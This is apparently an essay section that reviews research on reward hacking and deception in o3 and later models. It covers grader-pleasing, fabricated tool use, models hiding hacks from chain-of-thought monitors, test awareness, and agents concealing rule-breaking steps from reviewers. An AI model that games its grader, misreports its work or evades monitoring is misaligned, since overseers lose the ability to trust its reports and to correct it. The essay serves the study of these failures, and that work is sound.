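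Reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that the grader determines what a model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested that link on versions of o3 from the same run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

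| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so by default it behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, much more than earlier in training. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in the log test. They studied a single training run that lacked the safety training the released o3 received, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Even so, this is the best support for Mowshowitz's view that training had pushed o3 toward pleasing its grader. The evidence concerns promises and logs, and applying it to invented phone calls is still a guess.

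### An experiment to separate the explanations

The same method could test why o3 invents actions. Researchers would train one copy of o3 on documents saying that graders check every claimed action against a record of the tools used, and another on documents saying that graders read only the answer. Both sets of documents would describe users as wanting the truth. Researchers would then ask both copies questions that call for a tool the model lacks, such as a telephone, and count how often each claims to have used it. If o3 makes up actions to please a grader, the copy that expects a check should do it far less. If it is improvising a human character, the two copies should behave much alike, and documents about what ChatGPT can and can't do should reduce the false claims more than documents about grading.

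The deleted-reasoning explanation is easier to test. Researchers could ask o3 how it reached an answer, once with its earlier chain of thought still in the conversation and once without, and compare how often it makes up an account. OpenAI could also check whether training rewarded such fabrications by searching its records of o3's training for false claims of tool use that scored well.

Only OpenAI can do this with o3, since it has withdrawn the model from production and never released its weights. Much as Yin and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning, outsiders could still test the grader's effect on an open model. They would train one copy with a judge given only the answer and another with a judge also given the tool records, then take the tools away from both copies.

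## Whether the behavior can be trained away or only hidden

In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Mowshowitz argues that more training will only appear to stop o3 from trying to please its grader, even if training taught it to do so.

### Why Mowshowitz thinks there is no cure

Mowshowitz developed the argument in reply to Dwarkesh Patel's published questions. Patel asked whether reward hacking had any robust solution, and suggested training agents in many different environments. An exploit that works in one environment would fail in the next, so the agents would have to learn general skills.

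Mowshowitz answered that finding exploits is itself a general skill. A model trained on a thousand flawed scoring programs can learn to look for the flaws. The score also doesn't distinguish a hack from a legitimate optimization, because it doesn't measure whether a solution serves the task's purpose.

Mowshowitz concluded that reward hacking has "in an important sense no solution". Developers can choose rewards so that even hacking them does something useful, and they can mitigate the rest by attacking their own scoring systems, closing the loopholes they find and adding further checks. He thought diverse environments would probably help a little. In his view, some reward hacking will still get past these measures, and relying on them becomes a poor plan once models are much smarter than the people who train them.

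Mowshowitz's main worry is that penalties may only hide the behavior. Suppose a model can fake a result in ten ways and the grader detects eight of them. Penalties make those eight rarer, but the other two still earn a high score. The developer sees detected hacks fall toward zero and can't tell whether the model has become honest or has switched to the two that the grader misses. He calls this a "time bomb" because the developer believes the problem is solved while the model keeps getting more capable.

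Mowshowitz added that penalizing hacks in training teaches a model not to hack in training, which may not carry over fully to ordinary use. He compared the effort to a contest in which each side tries to deceive the other without being caught. Clamping down works if the developer can stay ahead of the model's ability to adapt, which will get harder.

Patel also asked whether companies would have to solve reward hacking anyway to make their models useful, in which case commercial pressure might produce alignment by default. Patel thought it would be odd to make agents reliable in every situation except those that involve taking over the world. Mowshowitz agreed that practical alignment is worth a lot of money, and thought almost every company was investing too little in it even on commercial grounds. But he expected companies to work hardest where the harm is visible, and hacks that customers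 don't notice don't reduce sales.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in the post, said he would worry less if models stopped strategizing about how to deceive users "millions of times a day" and if interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, showed that the fix hadn't just hidden the deception. Brundage thought this was achievable. Mowshowitz said it would help a lot but wouldn't reassure him, since a model that doesn't deceive could still bring disaster. He guessed that it would take a model that strongly does not want to deceive anyone, even when deception would serve its other priorities, and he considered that very tricky to get right.

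### The Most Forbidden Technique

Mowshowitz calls the mistake he considers worst "the most forbidden technique." *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique?*, a post by another writer, quotes his definition. Developers can use a technique such as reading the chain of thought to learn what method a model used to produce an output. Mowshowitz says they may train on the output but must never train on the method or on what the technique reveals, because the model will then learn to defeat the technique.

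o3's visible plan to fabricate an answer to the hard puzzle shows why. If OpenAI had lowered o3's score for writing such plans, o3 could have avoided the penalty by giving up fabrication or by no longer writing about it. Mowshowitz took the visible plan as good news, since it suggested that OpenAI wasn't using the technique, at least not directly.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* argues against an absolute ban. It would let a company train on interpretability results if the company ran its safety evaluations on the version of the model from before that training and released that version just as widely. The post compares the danger to natural selection, because detection removes the bad behaviors it catches, further training produces new ones, and after many rounds the ones left are those that detection misses. The conditions would preserve a baseline unaffected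 by this training, but evaluating the older version can't reveal a fault that the training introduced.

### The case for repair

METR also sees a commercial incentive to fix reward hacking, which hurts users and therefore developers' profits. But METR found the behavior in models from several companies that all had this incentive, which suggested that the problem isn't easy to solve.

A more capable model also has less need to cheat. If it can make a program run faster, it gains little by tampering with the timer. Difficulty may be one reason o3 cheated much more on METR's research tasks than on METR's other tasks. Greater capability is therefore a good reason to expect less cheating on any particular task, but a weaker reason to expect less cheating overall, because developers give better models harder work and some requests are impossible for any model.

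METR suggests repairing the training environment. When a monitor finds reward hacking, the developers fix the flaw in the scoring function instead of punishing the model. Punishment gives the model an incentive to hide its hacks, since it applies only when the monitor notices them. Fixing the scoring function removes that incentive because the hack no longer earns points, even if nobody detects it. METR considers this approach more robust than penalties but also more difficult.

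Training the behavior away is easiest when a program computes the score. If the score comes from another language model that accepts confident stories as true, there may be no single flaw to fix, and METR expects models to learn to convince such judges. A developer could still deal with claims like the one about the café phone calls fairly simply by giving the judge a record of the tools the model used.

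Punishing the model can miss the cause, as a recent case shows. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task whose published answer was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the error, but suspected that the answer key would reward the wrong answer and reasoned that answering honestly would lower its score. Correcting the key removes that conflict, whereas general lessons about honesty do not as long as the key rewards the wrong answer.

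Unclear instructions also cause some of this behavior. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that he was testing its "ability to play chess". It used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in none of 5 games. Five games is a small sample, and o3 had kept copying a finished model even after a clear rule against it. The ambiguity also doesn't explain why Astra didn't disclose its use of the engine.

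### What happened when training penalized the reasoning

In an early experiment published in March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong training pressure against reward hacking could lead a model to keep hacking while evading its monitor. METR cited this result when asking for more experiments.

Google later ran into the problem when a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly reached a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) described the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61 percent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the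 model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The model talked much less about hacking but apparently didn't hack less, so anyone who watched only the wording would have thought the penalty was working. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Nearly two thirds of the hacks would still have been visible in the reasoning at the end, so a monitor would have lost only part of its view.

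Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which points to the penalty as the cause. This is good evidence for Mowshowitz's warning about reasoning. It is weaker evidence for his broader claim that penalties on bad actions also teach concealment, because the penalty here also applied to the reasoning.

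The accident also complicates his praise for the major labs, which he said knew better than to use the technique, because a company can agree with the ban and still break it by mistake. An update to *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique?* says its author came to suspect that the post's results were mostly due to models whose developers had accidentally trained on their reasoning.

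Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their chain of thought. o3 mostly failed when OpenAI instructed it to change its chain of thought. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, better than any current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. A clean chain of thought is less reassuring from a model with that ability than from o3.

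### Attempts to train honesty

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train covert behavior out of o3. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but they couldn't rule out that part of the drop came from o3 recognizing that it was being tested. OpenAI gave the same general warning in its later metagaming study, that when bad behavior becomes less frequent, training may have removed it or only hidden it.

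OpenAI has also tried rewarding a model for admitting what it did, a method described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model answers, a system message prompts it to report on that answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the honesty of this report, and the score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that faked a result loses no reward by admitting it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers applied this training 25 percent of the time.

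One of OpenAI's examples resembles o3's fabrications on a small scale. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, made up evidence that it had done this by writing the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, though the actual counts didn't match. In its confession, it reported that it had not complied.

Across tests OpenAI designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's wording makes this a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model misbehaved in 40 percent of cases, for example, it would have left 11 percent of its violations unconfessed.

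OpenAI also ran an experiment in which a weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The tested model learned to fool the judge with its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Meanwhile, its confessions became more honest, and by the end it confessed in nearly all the cases where it had failed to comply. OpenAI thinks this happens because telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that will pass the judge. That is an assumption, and o3 easily invented a clipboard glitch to explain its false prime number, though it wasn't being rewarded for honesty at the time.

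Confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. They also failed mostly when the model was confused, since a model can't confess what it doesn't know is wrong. If o3 knew that it couldn't make phone calls, a confession might have exposed the calls to the café as invented. If it was improvising a human character, the confession might have confirmed them. Developers may also be tempted to penalize the answers that a model confesses to having faked. That would again penalize honesty, and Mowshowitz's objection would apply to confessions as much as to the chain of thought.

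*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives broader evidence that training can reduce these failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten failures, including deception under pressure, claims that a given source doesn't support, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, the agents proposed a method, used it to train a small open model, saw the scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

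For each failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in conversations where another model tried to provoke the behavior. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. These results support Patel's hope for varied training more than Mowshowitz's expectation that variety would help only a little. However, the benchmarks measured behavior and did not test whether the models had learned to find exploits.

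The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

The study covers failures that researchers already know how to measure, so it provides little evidence about hacks that no test detects. It mostly used small models, which are probably worse at concealment than the models Mowshowitz worries about. The agents themselves cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 monitored runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they caught cheating.

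### How later models score

OpenAI compared GPT-5, released in August 2025, with o3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* reported hallucination rates in typical chats of 22 percent for o3 and 4.8 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning. The newsletter calls this a 65 percent reduction, but a drop from 22 to 4.8 is 78 percent, so the 65 probably belongs to another measure. OpenAI also reported that deception in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, such as claiming an ability the model lacked, fell from 4.8 percent for o3 to 2.1 percent for GPT-5's reasoning answers.

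These are fair comparisons between the two models, but the results can't be compared with the PersonQA and SimpleQA figures in o3's system card, because those question sets test a model's recall. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.2* explains that the company now uses prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and has a grading model with web access look for factual errors in the answers.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5 barely differs from o3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports accuracies of 0.46 and 0.44 for two versions of GPT-5, with hallucination rates of 0.49 and 0.52. For o3, it reports an accuracy of 0.49 and a hallucination rate of 0.51. Both versions of GPT-5 seem to be the model that answers without long reasoning, so this doesn't contradict the improvement in chats. But both still attempted about 95 percent of the questions, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't taught GPT-5 to generally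 decline to answer when it doesn't know.

The gains on fabricated actions also look uneven. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested whether AI agents hide failures from the people who assign them work. GPT-5 did much better than other models on two of the tasks, probably because OpenAI had specifically trained it against deception, according to the paper. But when GPT-5 couldn't download a file, it still often wrote one itself. Mowshowitz would expect this pattern from fixing one visible fault at a time, but it doesn't show that the training made GPT-5 better at hiding the behavior.

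New forms of deception have also appeared. OpenAI found two in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. By March 2026, the system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* had added both to the tests from GPT-5's card. OpenAI could test for these behaviors only after finding them.

Companies write their own honesty tests, so their scores are hard to compare. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gave seven models the same software tasks and measured active and passive deception separately. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash deceived actively in 90.83 percent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in only 2.5 percent but deceived passively in 44.17 percent, so a low rate of one kind doesn't imply a low rate of the other. Claude Opus 4.8 had low rates of both, 3.33 percent active and 0 percent passive, which shows that a capable model can do well on both, at least in a test.

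Mowshowitz has acknowledged some of this progress. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he called the reduction in errors and hallucinations "a big deal". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its newest model was still low. A day later, in *AI #194* (2026), he listed the news that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. These judgments are consistent with what he wrote in April 2025, when he allowed that mitigations might be good enough for most uses but predicted trouble in the long run.

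The strongest reason to doubt the newer scores is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In 48 percent of samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how such awareness can change behavior. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the rate to 7 percent. The same line had hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

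Fable 5.2 had also cheated far less than any other model on a broader benchmark, and its transcripts looked so honest that peralice first suspected the graders' flags were false alarms. But peralice then found that Fable's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. This is close to what Mowshowitz predicted, with fewer obvious hacks and a false account that only a careful reader would catch. However, the finding comes from a couple of days' work by one person, who calls it very tentative, and it doesn't show that penalties in training caused the behavior.

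Anthropic looked for test awareness inside its models and found that it shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Developers could start by running every honesty test with and without a line announcing the test, as peralice did, and publishing both rates. A large gap would be a clear warning, but a small one would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes the test without the line would behave the same way in both versions.
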